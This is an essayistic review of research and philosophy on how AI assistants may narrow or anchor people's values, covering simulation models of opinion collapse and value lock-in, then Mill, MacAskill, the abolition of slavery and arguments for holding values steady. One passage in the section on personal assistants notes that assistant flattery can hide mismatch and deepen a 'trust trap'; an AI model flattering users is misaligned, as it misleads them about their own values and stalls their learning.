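To see what happens when people exchange opinions instead of numbers, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", simulated by the same model, and then restated their views in fewer than ten words. They took the authority to be an expert, but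 it got its opinions from the group. A larger model placed each statement on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposite stances.

After 200 rounds, the variety of opinions had collapsed on all four topics, with opinions clustered near 0.1 or 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs. On the Ginsburg question, opinions started in two clusters and ended in one, at around 0.9.

The prompts may partly explain why opinions ended at the extremes. They required an unambiguous stance and barred the simulated people from calling the issue complex, which left little room for a view near the middle. The authority also had to pick one of the existing opinions rather than blend them. The convergence is harder to attribute to the setup, although one language model played every part and its own leanings could have produced some of the agreement. The simulated people received no new evidence, so the simulation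 doesn't test whether a group that has converged would ignore it. Qiu and colleagues say they would like to simulate this next.

### What changes when the question is about values

Suppose the residents ask what children owe their parents, rather than how many hours care takes. The model requires a quantity that everyone can measure independently and without bias, and nobody measures a duty that way. It also represents each view as a single number, but residents who think a child should pay for care and those who think a child owes nothing differ in their reasons as well as their conclusions.

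The bigger loss is the standard for judging an outcome bad. In the model, disagreement disappears on both sides of the threshold, with people agreeing on the truth below it and on something else above it. If the question has no true answer, the model provides no way to distinguish healthy agreement from unhealthy agreement, since variety falls in both cases.

The mistake about sources and the declining weight of new experience do carry over to values. A resident who hears the assistant speak warmly of live-in care may take this as independent support for her view, although the assistant learned it from her and her neighbours. The son who took in his father learned over eight months what the duty involves, but if he and everyone around him already feel certain because of echoes, those months will influence their views less than they should. This would be a loss even if no answer about duties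 is true, as long as experience and argument ought to have some influence on people's values.

### Assistants that remember who people were

Qiu and colleagues model one assistant that serves everybody. At Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each person a personal assistant and let circumstances change. Their model represents a user's values as a point $V$ in a space with many dimensions, and the assistant's picture of those values as another point, $M$. A third point, $E$, stands for the environment, meaning the values that would serve the person best under current conditions. In the town, $E$ might move as parents live longer and have fewer children to look after them. For a single user, the equations are

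$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M),$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The person learns from experience at rate $w$, and the assistant updates its picture of her at rate $\lambda$ (unrelated to the trusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$). Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but it works as a measure of influence. It sets how strongly an assistant that acts on its picture of her pulls her back towards that picture.

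Let $E$ drift at a constant speed $v$. In the long run everything moves at this speed, with the person behind the environment and the assistant behind the person. For $M$ to move at speed $v$, it must trail $V$ by $v/\lambda$. The assistant therefore pulls her back with a force of $\alpha v/\lambda$, and she must fall far enough behind $E$ for her own learning to overcome this and still carry her forward at speed $v$. Her steady lag is

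$$\frac{(\alpha + \lambda)\,v}{\lambda w}.$$

At the default settings in the paper's simulations ($\lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$ and $v = 0.002$), the lag is 0.04 when the assistant has no influence. It rises to 0.08 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.24 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The table shows these distances converted into time, along with two other results from the same equations.

| Influence of the assistant, $\alpha$ | Steady lag | Steps behind the environment | Steps to halve the distance after a sudden change | Speed of change when institutions follow their people |
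|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 14 | 1/2 of the outside drift |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 32 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 89 | 1/7 |

The user has little reason to notice the lag. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant less when its picture of them looks out of date, but the gap between $V$ and $M$ is $v/\lambda$, or 0.02, at every level of influence, so by their formula use stays at about 99.8 per cent. They call this a trust trap, in which the assistant keeps fitting its user well while both fall behind. Flattery can make the trap worse by hiding what little mismatch there is.

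Tomašev and colleagues describe the effect as value lock-in. In their simulation of an extreme sudden change, the population with $\alpha = 0.5$ stays far from its new environment until the run ends at step 150. But they also prove that the basic system is stable for every positive setting, so people always catch up eventually after a single change. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the distance halves about every 89 steps, so the run ends too early to show the population catching up. This is anchoring in the terms defined earlier, because the means of revising values still work, but slowly.

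The paper also proves that any fixed amount of influence makes the fit worse, so the best setting is as close to zero as possible. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the assistant learns only about its user's past, never about the world, so it can only hold her back. An assistant that told the woman with the sick father about a new respite scheme would increase her rate of learning, $w$, and reduce her lag.

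One extension covers the opposite case, in which people learn some of what they know about the world through an assistant that tailors the information to its picture of them. If half of what they learn comes through the assistant and $\alpha = 0.1$, the lag formula gives 0.18 instead of 0.08. The lag is larger because people learn less from the world directly and the assistant pulls them back more strongly.

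### When institutions follow their people

So far the environment has moved independently of what people value. But councils, employers and courts also respond to public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues add this by letting the environment move towards the population's average values, $\bar V$, at a rate $\kappa$:

$$\dot E = v + \kappa(\bar V - E).$$

People lag behind the environment, so this term pulls the environment back towards them. They are then following something slower, and the whole system settles at a speed of

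$$\frac{v}{1 + \dfrac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

The last column of the table uses $\kappa = 0.05$. Institutions that follow their people halve the speed of change even without assistants, because people take time to learn. At $\alpha = 0.5$, change is a seventh as fast as the outside drift. The paper calls this double stagnation.

This slowdown would be difficult to detect from inside the town. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the distance between residents and their institutions is now about 0.034, compared with 0.24 when the environment moved independently. A survey asking whether people's values suited the way the town was run would find a close match, because the institutions had slowed down along with the residents' values.

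### Social ties and developer-written principles

To study homogenisation rather than anchoring, Tomašev and colleagues keep the environment fixed and give each group its own best values. Each assistant's model of its user then comes to match the user's values exactly, so $M = V$ and the term $\alpha(M - V)$ vanishes. The personal assistant therefore has no effect on the values anyone ends up with, however strong its influence, and any remaining homogenisation must have another cause.

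Social ties are one source of narrowing. Consider a model of two groups whose best values lie at +1 and −1, in which people learn from experience at a rate $w$ and drift towards one another at a rate $s$. If the two rates are equal, the groups settle at +1/3 and −1/3. As social ties strengthen, both groups approach zero, which suits neither. This result assumes that people keep listening to people who disagree with them. When the model lets people ignore anyone too different, or regularly replace their contacts with people who think like them, distinct clusters survive.

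Principles written by the developer are another source. Suppose that every assistant's picture of its user is also drawn, at a rate $g$, towards one fixed point $C$ that represents the developer's principles. The picture then never quite catches up with the user, and each person feels a lasting pull towards $C$ of strength

$$a = \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lambda + g}.$$

If $C$ lies midway between the two groups, they settle at $\pm w/(w + a + 2s)$. With no social ties and $g = \lambda = 0.1$, they settle at ±0.5 when $\alpha = 0.1$ and at about ±0.17 when $\alpha = 0.5$. Residents who have never met can therefore grow alike because one company wrote the principles behind all their assistants. If the principles favour one group, the other does most of the moving. With $C$ at +1 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the group that belongs at −1 moves to about +0.67.

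A similar pull can arise without written principles if assistants train on each other's output faster than they learn from their users. Treating principles as a fixed point may overstate their effect, because developers can revise them, and a principle might require an assistant to set out several views of what children owe their parents instead of favouring one. Tomašev and colleagues themselves suggest principles that vary with context.

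### The adaptive remedy

Because a fixed level of influence always costs something in a changing environment, Tomašev and colleagues propose letting it vary. Influence falls when the user's values are far from the environment and returns to its usual level $\alpha_0$ once she has caught up:

$$\dot\alpha = -\eta\,\alpha\,\lVert V - E\rVert^2 + k(\alpha_0 - \alpha).$$

Here $\eta$ sets how quickly the influence falls and $k$ how quickly it recovers. In a simulated sudden change, the drop in influence let the user adapt, but the assistant's estimate of her values stayed near her old ones, so she moved partway back toward them once its influence recovered. Raising the assistant's learning rate $\lambda$ in proportion to the same squared distance largely prevented this return.

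Both adjustments require the assistant to know $E$. It would have to judge how far a user's values are from the ones that would serve her best, even though it is supposed to leave those values to her. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would need stand-in signals, but a poor one could do harm. If the signal were agreement with the neighbours, for instance, the assistant would withdraw its support from a dissenter when she disagreed with them most.

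An assistant can learn faster at all times without $E$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the lag falls from 0.24 to 0.08. But an assistant that updates this quickly may mistake a bad night for a change of values, as it might with the exhausted daughter who asked at two in the morning whether she could stop visiting. Tomašev and colleagues expect rapid updates to cause unwanted swings.

### Whether an optimal set of values exists

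The whole analysis measures people against $E$, so it matters whether such a point exists and whether approaching it is good. Tomašev and colleagues see norms as solutions to practical problems of living together. If the local hospital sends patients home early and expects a relative to look after them, a family that relies on paid care will struggle. Fitting in by having a relative provide the care helps the family whether or not the hospital's policy is fair.

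Even in this practical sense, there may be no single best point. A town might do well if most families provide care at home and employers allow for it, or if most families pay for care and taxes support good care homes. A compromise that left people with neither flexible jobs nor affordable care homes could be worse than both. The model's measure of well-being has one peak, so it can't represent this choice.

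Values that fit the environment can also be wrong. Suppose the council stops inspecting care homes, and families who no longer check on their parents find life easier. In the model, $E$ moves towards indifference, and people who keep their old standards count as badly adapted. The anchored residents, 120 steps behind, may be the only ones still visiting their parents. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish adaptive from harmful drift, and that attachment to past values could protect people when, for example, human rights protections erode. They disclaim any ethical conclusion, although they label the speed at which $E$ moves "societal progress".

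The mathematics holds without the assumption. $E$ could stand for wherever a person's experience and reasoning would take her without the assistant. The lag then measures how much longer she takes to get there with the assistant, and whether that delay is good depends on where she was going. This interpretation makes the result less alarming but more plausible.

Either way, the simulation covers only part of how a society changes. Nobody in the simulated population has children or dies, and Tomašev and colleagues limit their conclusions to change within a generation. In the town, young people would start with assistants that had no long record of them, so they might escape much of their parents' anchoring. They would still be exposed to any principles that all the assistants shared.

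### What decides between narrowing and diversity

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that the same technology can homogenise a population or leave it varied. They list conditions that affect the outcome and that researchers could measure, including how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how far assistants adapt to their users, how varied people's questions are, and how readily people accept the advice and act on it.

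Among these feedback loops, personalisation has the clearest mathematical model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writing style rather than values. Each writer has a preferred style and a degree of conformity $k$, and drifts towards a mixture that gives weight $k$ to the assistant's style and $1 - k$ to their own preference. If everyone shares one fixed assistant, the difference between any two writers shrinks to $1 - k$ times the difference between their preferred styles, or 20 per cent of it when $k = 0.8$.

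Retraining the shared assistant on what the writers produce leaves this figure at 20 per cent, provided that all writers conform equally. This moves the common style towards the writers' own preferences but doesn't bring the writers any closer together, so sharing an assistant causes the narrowing in this model. The feedback loop does more damage in the model of Qiu and colleagues because people become more certain each time they see the same evidence again.

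With personal assistants, the surviving fraction becomes

$$\frac{1 - k}{1 - \rho k},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of each assistant's retraining that comes from its own user rather than from everybody. At $k = 0.8$, two-thirds personalisation preserves about 43 per cent of the difference between writers, and full personalisation preserves all of it. In simulations with 100 writers of varying conformity, the paper's measure of diversity rose from 0.057 without personalisation to 0.171 with full personalisation.

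The model gives every writer a preferred style that never changes, so its result would be reassuring about values only if they were fixed too. A study of value formation has to allow for values that change. In the DeepMind model, an assistant that learns only from its own user holds her back. When values can change, such an assistant therefore preserves variety but also anchors each user to the values she already has.

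Using more models may also help, at least with the quality of their output. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. They retrained the models on their pooled output for ten rounds and tested how well the models still predicted human-written text. A single model did best at first, because it had all the text, but it deteriorated quickly. Over the full ten rounds, the group of four performed best in the main experiment. The best number of models rose with more rounds, and with larger models it reached 16. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with human text in each round helped, but didn't remove the advantage of having several models.

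Hodel and West attribute the advantage to each model having learned something different, so one model's output could still inform another. Their experiment measures text prediction and involves no people, so it supports only a limited conclusion about values. A group of models could predict text well and still give everyone the same advice about their parents.

Counting companies would also overstate the variety on offer. Hodel and West use a measure from ecology, the effective number of models, which equals $\exp(-\sum_i x_i \ln x_i)$ when model $i$ has share $x_i$. If one assistant handles 85 per cent of the town's questions and three others handle 5 per cent each, the effective number is 1.8, not four. Even 1.8 is too high if the four give similar answers, which they may do if their developers trained them on much the same text.

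Uptake affects all of these results. It appears as $\lambda_2$ in the model of Qiu and colleagues, as part of $\alpha$ in the DeepMind model, and as $k$ in the model of writing. When uptake is zero, people's values or styles develop as if the assistant weren't there. People partly choose how much to conform, and Thejaswi and colleagues show why they might conform too much. In their model, a writer gains from a style that readers find familiar, loses something by giving up her own, and benefits from standing out. Other writers also benefit from the contrast she provides, but she ignores this when choosing her style. If the gain from familiarity has weight 3 and the other two each have weight 1, writers give the assistant's style a weight of 2/3, although 1/2 would be best for the group as a whole. Diversity, measured by squared distance, would be 2.25 times as high at 1/2 as at 2/3.

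The town might face a similar problem. A family that follows the standard advice has less to explain to its relatives, but its neighbours lose an example of doing things differently. This does harm only if someone would have learned from the example or valued it. In the writing model, the inefficiency disappears when the weight on standing out is zero, and convergence is then just useful standardisation.

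How much people conform in practice is largely unknown. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish asking an assistant for information from delegating to it, which they define as acting on its answer with little checking or thought. They note that most studies record what people intend or report, rather than what they do with an assistant's advice. They also argue that filtering machine-written text out of training data would not break the loop, because the people who write the remaining text may already have taken such advice.

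## The case for keeping values open to change

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people can learn from neighbours who live differently, and that this variety is also valuable in itself. Later writers have added arguments based on the history of moral error and the harm of irreversible choices.

### Mill's experiments in living

Mill argues that people need to hear opposing opinions because they are often wrong and, even when right, tend to hold only part of the truth. He thinks they need to see different ways of living for the same reason. Debate alone won't settle whether an old man keeps his dignity when he lives with his daughter, but neighbours can learn from a few families who try it and a few who try something else. Mill calls such attempts "experiments of living" and says people should be free to make them at their own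 risk.

Mill treats custom as evidence of what earlier people learned. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it, and even a sound lesson may not suit someone whose circumstances or character are unusual. Mill also objects when people follow a good and suitable custom only because it is the custom. They make no choice, so they get no practice at working out what is best or at wanting it. He compares the moral faculties to muscles, which grow stronger only with use.

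This last objection would apply even to an assistant that always gave excellent advice. If the woman whose father had a stroke follows its advice each week, her father may be well looked after while she learns little about what she owes him. Mill similarly imagines "automatons in human form" that could build houses and try legal cases, and he thinks replacing people with them would be a loss. But he offers no evidence for his comparison with muscles, which is an empirical claim, and nobody can deliberate about everything. A person who follows custom about funerals may have more attention left for deciding whether to leave her job. The damage Mill fears would come from handing over judgement across most of life.

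Mill then asks why people who don't want to live unusually should tolerate those who do. One answer is that they can copy whatever works without taking the risk themselves. Mill concedes that very few experiments would improve on established practice, which is a reason to want many of them. If one unusual arrangement in a hundred is better than the custom, a town where five families each try a different one has about a 5 per cent chance of finding an improvement, while a town with a hundred such families has about a 63 per cent chance.

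The conventional families also benefit, though less obviously. Mill thinks people who never meet an alternative forget the reasons for their own practices, follow them mechanically, and abandon them at the first real challenge. A family that has to explain to its neighbours why the grandmother lives in the household is more likely to remember the reasons.

His historical evidence is much weaker. He credits Europe's progress to its diversity and claims that China had stood still for thousands of years, although in that time the Chinese had adopted Buddhism and invented printing. His account of how uniformity can go unnoticed is more useful. He says the pressure to conform allows change "provided all change together", as when everyone must dress alike but the fashion changes twice a year. The same is true of a town whose shared view of elder care keeps changing with no argument behind the changes.

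Mill borrows from the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt the idea that people develop differently only if they have both freedom and a "variety of situations". A feed or a shared assistant can leave people free to choose anything while exposing them to fewer kinds of life. Mill feared that people who stop seeing differences soon can't imagine them, so any resistance has to come early, and in 1859 he thought England had already lost much of its variety. But over the next 110 years Parliament gave women the vote and legalised sex between men, so people who read the same newspapers evidently kept more capacity for dissent than he expected.

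### Past errors and present confidence

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill points out that people have been very confident of views that almost everyone now finds abominable. Aristotle was clever, morally serious and ahead of his time on many questions, yet he justified slavery because he thought some people's good lives depended on it. MacAskill concludes that people today probably hold beliefs just as bad. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he adds that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress, so believing that we have progressed is poor evidence that we have.

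People may not correct errors in their values as reliably as they correct errors in maps. Old maps were full of mistakes, but it doesn't follow that current maps are, because a mapmaker can sail along the coast and check. But people in a world that the Nazis had won would be checking their values against feelings the regime had taught them.

MacAskill also seems to argue in a circle, since he uses present values to judge past ones wrong and then calls present values unreliable. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that step. Aristotle and a modern reader disagree about slavery, and both are sure of their views. If moral questions have right answers, at least one of the two is gravely mistaken despite being sure, and the argument doesn't have to assume which.

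The historian Christopher Brown, on whose work MacAskill relies, questions whether people who accepted slavery were confident that it was right. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he says that it takes no great insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong, and that antislavery feeling was widespread in Britain by the 1780s. He says people disliked slavery but also thought it was how the world worked, and compares them to people today who, in his view, know that eating animals is cruel and eat them anyway.

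If Brown is right, the British mostly lacked the will to act on a value they half held. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, likewise reads MacAskill as asking people to end their moral inconsistencies more than to find new values. Keeping values open to change then has to include letting people organise around a standard that hardly anyone follows, even though nearly everyone acknowledges it.

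### Whether abolition could have failed

In 1787 a small group of activists in London set out to end Britain's trade in enslaved Africans. Within a few years, pamphlets and petitions had spread across the country and people were boycotting sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and the navy spent decades suppressing the trade of other nations. According to Wyman-McCarthy, MacAskill considers abolition one of the most important changes of values in history and denies that it was inevitable. He thinks values were unsettled after the American Revolution and could have changed in several ways, depending on what activists, writers, politicians and enslaved rebels did.

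MacAskill focuses on why so many people who were neither slaves nor slaveholders came to oppose slavery, which he finds harder to explain than the resistance of enslaved people. In a passage quoted by Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, he says a full history would cover the countless acts of resistance by enslaved people, but he agrees with Brown that there is no mystery about why they resisted.

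Historians have argued since 1944 about why Britain abandoned slavery. That year Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, proposed that it did so because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. According to Wyman-McCarthy, research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits by showing that the slave economy stayed very profitable well into the nineteenth century. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Brown says he knows of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. He thinks that, from the standpoint of the eighteenth century, what happened in the nineteenth was "very unlikely".

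Timing is the best reason to doubt Brown. The abolition movement arose in the same country and period as the Industrial Revolution, and he admits that historians haven't settled the connection. Slave labour might eventually have become inefficient in an industrial economy. Brown answers that owners also used slaves as soldiers, household servants and displays of wealth, and for sex, so they would have wanted to keep them even if factories didn't need them. He gives no weight to the idea that people grow kinder as they grow richer, since the wealthiest European nations of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery. He is a little more receptive to a political version of this argument, in which wider voting rights empowered people who could afford to take part in politics but not to own slaves.

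Brown's own explanation is that the American Revolution made slavery a political issue, because each side blamed the other for it. He thinks it was improbable that any movement against slavery would appear at all, but once one existed and each generation had to argue about slavery, some legal attack on it became far more likely. He is more guarded in the Asterisk interview, where he says that abolition wasn't inevitable but that he isn't calling it unlikely. He also claims in the interview that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force, which is hard to reconcile with Haiti, where enslaved people began their own revolution in 1791.

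MacAskill needs only the weaker claim that abolition could have failed, and the evidence that slavery was still profitable supports it fairly well. If moral errors don't correct themselves with time, a society that silences its critics may never correct its own. But leaving critics free doesn't guarantee correction, because people had questioned slavery here and there for two thousand years without ending it.

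The example of the Quakers, who did much of the organising for abolition, suggests that tolerating dissent helps values change. Brown says they had no fixed orthodoxy and made more room for dissenters than other denominations did. One dissenter, Benjamin Lay, saw slavery at first hand in Barbados and then used guerrilla theatre to denounce Quakers who owned slaves. Many people thought him an oddball, but refusing to own slaves later became a test of being a proper Quaker. Tolerance had let the new value in, but the Quakers then spread it among themselves by demanding conformity, which Mill would have been less inclined to support.

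### What waiting is worth

MacAskill thinks moral uncertainty (not knowing which moral views are correct) gives people a reason to preserve option value, the benefit of being able to choose later, when they may know more. Suppose a town council is about to adopt a charter on elder care that no later council can amend. One draft obliges families to house their frail parents, and the other lets families decide. The right charter is worth 100 units and the wrong one nothing. The councillors are 60 per cent confident that the first draft is right, so adopting it now is worth 60 units on average.

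They could instead leave the question to the next generation. If the delay costs a tenth of the benefit, and a later council chooses correctly with probability $r$, waiting is worth $90r$. It beats acting now when

$$90r > 60, \quad \text{or} \quad r > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Waiting is worth only 54 units if the later council is no wiser ($r = 0.6$), but 72 if it chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time. In general, waiting is better when $r$ exceeds $p/(1-c)$, where $p is present confidence and $c$ is the fraction of value lost by delaying. At 90 per cent confidence and with the same loss from delay, even an infallible later council would only equal the result of acting now. Past errors matter here because they give councillors who feel 90 per cent sure a reason to be less confident.

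The answer also depends on how much harm the wrong charter would do. If it did as much harm as the right one did good, acting now would be worth only 20 units. If delay reduced both the harm and the benefit by a tenth, waiting would then be better whenever $r$ exceeded about 61 per cent.

The case for keeping values open to change depends most on the assumption that people will judge better later. A perfect reasoner who can get more evidence without giving anything up can't expect to choose worse because of it. But the people who decide later will be different people, and feedback loops like those in Qiu and colleagues' model could have made them more confident without improving their judgment.

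The example also assumes that they will get to choose. If the chance of that is $q$, waiting is worth $90qr$, so with $r = 0.8$ waiting is the better choice only when $q$ is above about 83 per cent. Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, makes this objection to the idea that preventing extinction lets wiser descendants decide what to do. He says that careful and well-meaning descendants would avoid most terrible futures anyway, and he worries about futures in which events pass a point of no return and such people never gain control.

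Finally, the council faces a stark choice only because nobody can amend the charter. It could instead adopt home care as an ordinary by-law, get some of the benefit now and see how families cope. A general policy of waiting would have been monstrous in the case of abolition, because every year Parliament spent deliberating was another year of slavery for people who had no say in the matter. Option value counts against choices that nobody can reverse, but a later Parliament could have repealed the act of 1833.

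### What records of ordinary conduct leave out

People's judgement will not improve much over time if they take guidance from systems that have learned mainly from how most people already behave. In *Taking Turing by surprise*, Delacroix (2018) examines inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from what they do. Although such a system can in principle keep up with moral change by updating as behaviour changes, Delacroix thinks it would reinforce the status quo, partly because it is unlikely to pick up the significance of isolated civil disobedience or morally courageous acts.

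If such a system had observed a thousand Quaker households in Lay's time, and only one refused to have anything to do with slavery, its best-fitting model would give refusal a probability of 0.1 per cent. That figure would accurately describe how the households behaved, but it would be a poor guide to what their grandchildren would think. Lay mattered because of his reason for refusing and the embarrassment he caused, which a count of behaviour would not include.

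Language models are better placed in one respect, because they learn from text, and many dissenters' pamphlets survive in libraries. An assistant could state Lay's case if a user thought to ask for it. Giving extra weight to rare behaviour would not solve the problem, because most people who defy their neighbours do not have a moral insight like Lay's. Frequency alone can't show which dissenters are worth hearing, so somebody has to consider their reasons.

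Those reasons may have nothing to do with improving society's knowledge. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) complains that MacAskill's focus on total wellbeing gives conscience a low place. The complaint has some force, because Lay opposed slaveholding as a sin, not as an experiment to benefit later generations. A society that tolerated him only for his usefulness might have stopped doing so long before he proved useful.

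Delacroix shares Mill's worry that moral abilities weaken when people don't use them. She accepts that people have to rely on authorities for some decisions, but fears that if they hand over the question of how to live, they may lose the ability to ask it. In her view ethics is always unfinished, so asking the question matters as much as any answer. The option-value argument, by contrast, treats openness as a means of finding the right answer, which implies that people could give it up once they had found that answer.

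### An exploratory world and a long reflection

MacAskill wants a "morally exploratory" world, in which people keep testing their values against alternatives. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson's review of his book on Overcoming Bias, quotes many of the details. MacAskill wants to prevent even small lock-ins, encourage political experiments and protect the forms of free speech that let better ideas spread. A society can win out over others because it has more children or a faster-growing economy, but neither makes its values better. He would prefer that reasoning, reflection and empathy decide which values win out.

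The long reflection applies the same idea on a larger scale. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* summarises Ord's account in *The Precipice*, in which humanity would first drastically reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes, then work out what is of value, and only then fulfil its potential, for example by settling other stars. Ord suggests the middle stage might take centuries or more. MacAskill has proposed 10,000 to a million years, with ten billion people debating throughout. As a share of a billion-year future, 10,000 years is equivalent to about seven hours in an eighty-year life.

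He would let AI systems contribute arguments but leave the judgements to people, at least for a long time. He says it would be reckless to simply tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and do it, because that would not keep options open. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he says he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

A society that lets people question any value may abandon compassion as well as cruelty. Defenders of openness can answer that critics are able to undo a bad change as long as they remain free. This answer fails if the people who made the change abolish that freedom. If an open society runs a 1 per cent risk each century of losing it permanently, the chance that the society is still open after 10,000 years is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent.

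On the council's figures, waiting that long would be worth at most 33 units, compared with 60 for acting at once. Even if reflection found the right answer nine times in ten, the risk would have to stay below about 0.3 per cent a century for waiting to be the better choice. A society that wants to stay open for that long has to defend its openness, which creates other problems.

### The powers needed to keep things open

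MacAskill describes a problem he calls the lock-in paradox, in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

The paradox is milder than it sounds when the protected institutions are ones such as elections and free speech, because these let people revise almost everything else. If people can also amend the protections through a slow procedure, nothing is permanently closed to revision. Still, the protections are not neutral. Some families in the town believe that a child's duty to a parent is not a matter for debate, and by continuing to debate it, the town rejects that belief. Their grandchildren might agree with them and regret inheriting an open society, though they would be free to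 say so and to change it.

Hanson is more worried about enforcement, because a body strong enough to protect a long reflection and limit competition between nations could lock in its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than through competition, and says MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) points out that irreversible change usually comes from many small local choices rather than one dramatic decision. Over a few decades, these choices add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take something like a world government, far more intrusive than anything needed to prevent nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and start to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely.

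Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that the long reflection could begin. Humanity might need a global government to remove the risk of nuclear war, and might have to alter human nature to gain the intelligence MacAskill hopes for. People would want to reflect on both choices before making them. Once the reflection started, a group that expected to gain by exploring the galaxy first would have a motive to break it, and the more likely others thought such a breach was, the less reason they would have to hold back. Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer to find, since good values can conflict. The philosophers might defend whatever had made their reflection possible, as Aristotle defended slavery.

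These objections seriously weaken the case for a general pause on irreversible change. They apply much less to a society that keeps changing and refuses only the few choices that nobody could ever reverse, because it could do this with weaker powers. The distinction isn't sharp, since a change may be reversible in principle but far too difficult to reverse in practice. But MacAskill offers the long reflection as an ideal, and his case for political experiments and free speech doesn't depend on it. Hanson himself endorses the experiments and says more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt, although he doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far.

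### Who pays for the experiments

Mill defended experiments that people make at their own risk, but the values people argue about most concern how they treat each other. If a family tries letting an old man manage alone, he takes the risk, and he may be unable to object. If a hundred families try something new and ninety-nine do worse than the custom, others can learn from the results, but some of the parents are harmed. Mill lets society restrain acts that harm others, and he thinks the restraint does people good by developing their concern for one another. This exception deals with the clear cases but considerably narrows his argument, which protects an eccentric who lives alone far better than it protects new ways of treating people who depend on others.

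Long periods of reflection also harm the people who live through them. Stocker quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether living people should serve as caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, so that others could someday dance on the floor above. Reflecting for 10,000 years would put some 500 generations in that position.

Even a successful change of values can harm people who had no part in deciding it. Brown calls the end of legal slavery indisputable progress, but he also says that European powers later used their record against slavery as an excuse for colonising Africa. He adds that the abolitionists took little interest in what enslaved people wanted for their own lives. The town could avoid a small version of this mistake by letting families arrange care as they like and regularly sending someone to ask the parents in private how it is going.

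## The case for holding values steady

Someone who admires the abolitionists may still worry about a society that changes its values quickly and can't tell good changes from bad ones. Several writers think such change is more dangerous than stagnation, or that some things are worth keeping even when replacing them would be an improvement. They disagree about what a society should protect, and the steadiness they want mostly differs from the kind that a recommendation feed or an AI assistant produces.

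### Fast change and weak selection

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that humans got ahead of other animals by copying one another while natural selection acted on what they copied. Groups with helpful customs spread at the expense of groups with harmful ones. This works only if groups differ enough and selection is strong enough, relative to how fast the environment changes and how fast customs drift.

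Hanson thinks these conditions held three hundred years ago. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures lived largely apart and changed reluctantly, and war, famine and disease regularly tested them. Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for large cultural changes. The peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into what he calls a single elite monoculture. Cultures hardly ever die now, because of peace and wealth. The main pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

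Hanson gives no equations, but a simple calculation illustrates why the balance matters. Suppose that in each generation selection removes a fraction $s$ of a custom's distance from the version that would best keep the community going, and random changes then shift it by a typical amount $\sigma$. In the long run its typical distance from that version is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{s(2-s)}}.$$

If selection removes half the distance each time, this is about $1.15\sigma$. If selection removes only a twentieth and the random changes are twice as large, the custom ends up about five and a half times as far away. With no selection, the distance grows without limit.

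Hanson thinks technology and business practices are improving faster than ever, because one firm can try a new method by itself. He worries about drift in norms that a single family can't easily change. A family in the town can switch to a better wheelchair, but it can't change what employers expect of daughters. Such norms may drift at random, or people may return to natural tendencies that selection had once suppressed, towards more leisure and less self-control. *Morally Full Of Ourselves* adds that people's behaviour depends on context, so modern conditions may trigger responses that no longer suit them, while selection is too weak to correct the mistake.

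His clearest evidence is low fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and small religious groups such as the Amish, who double every twenty years, to inherit what remains. At that rate a group of one million would pass eight billion in about 260 years, if its birth rate held and its children stayed in the group through all thirteen doublings. He also mentions mental illness, drug addiction and overspending on medicine, but these could have many causes besides weak selection.

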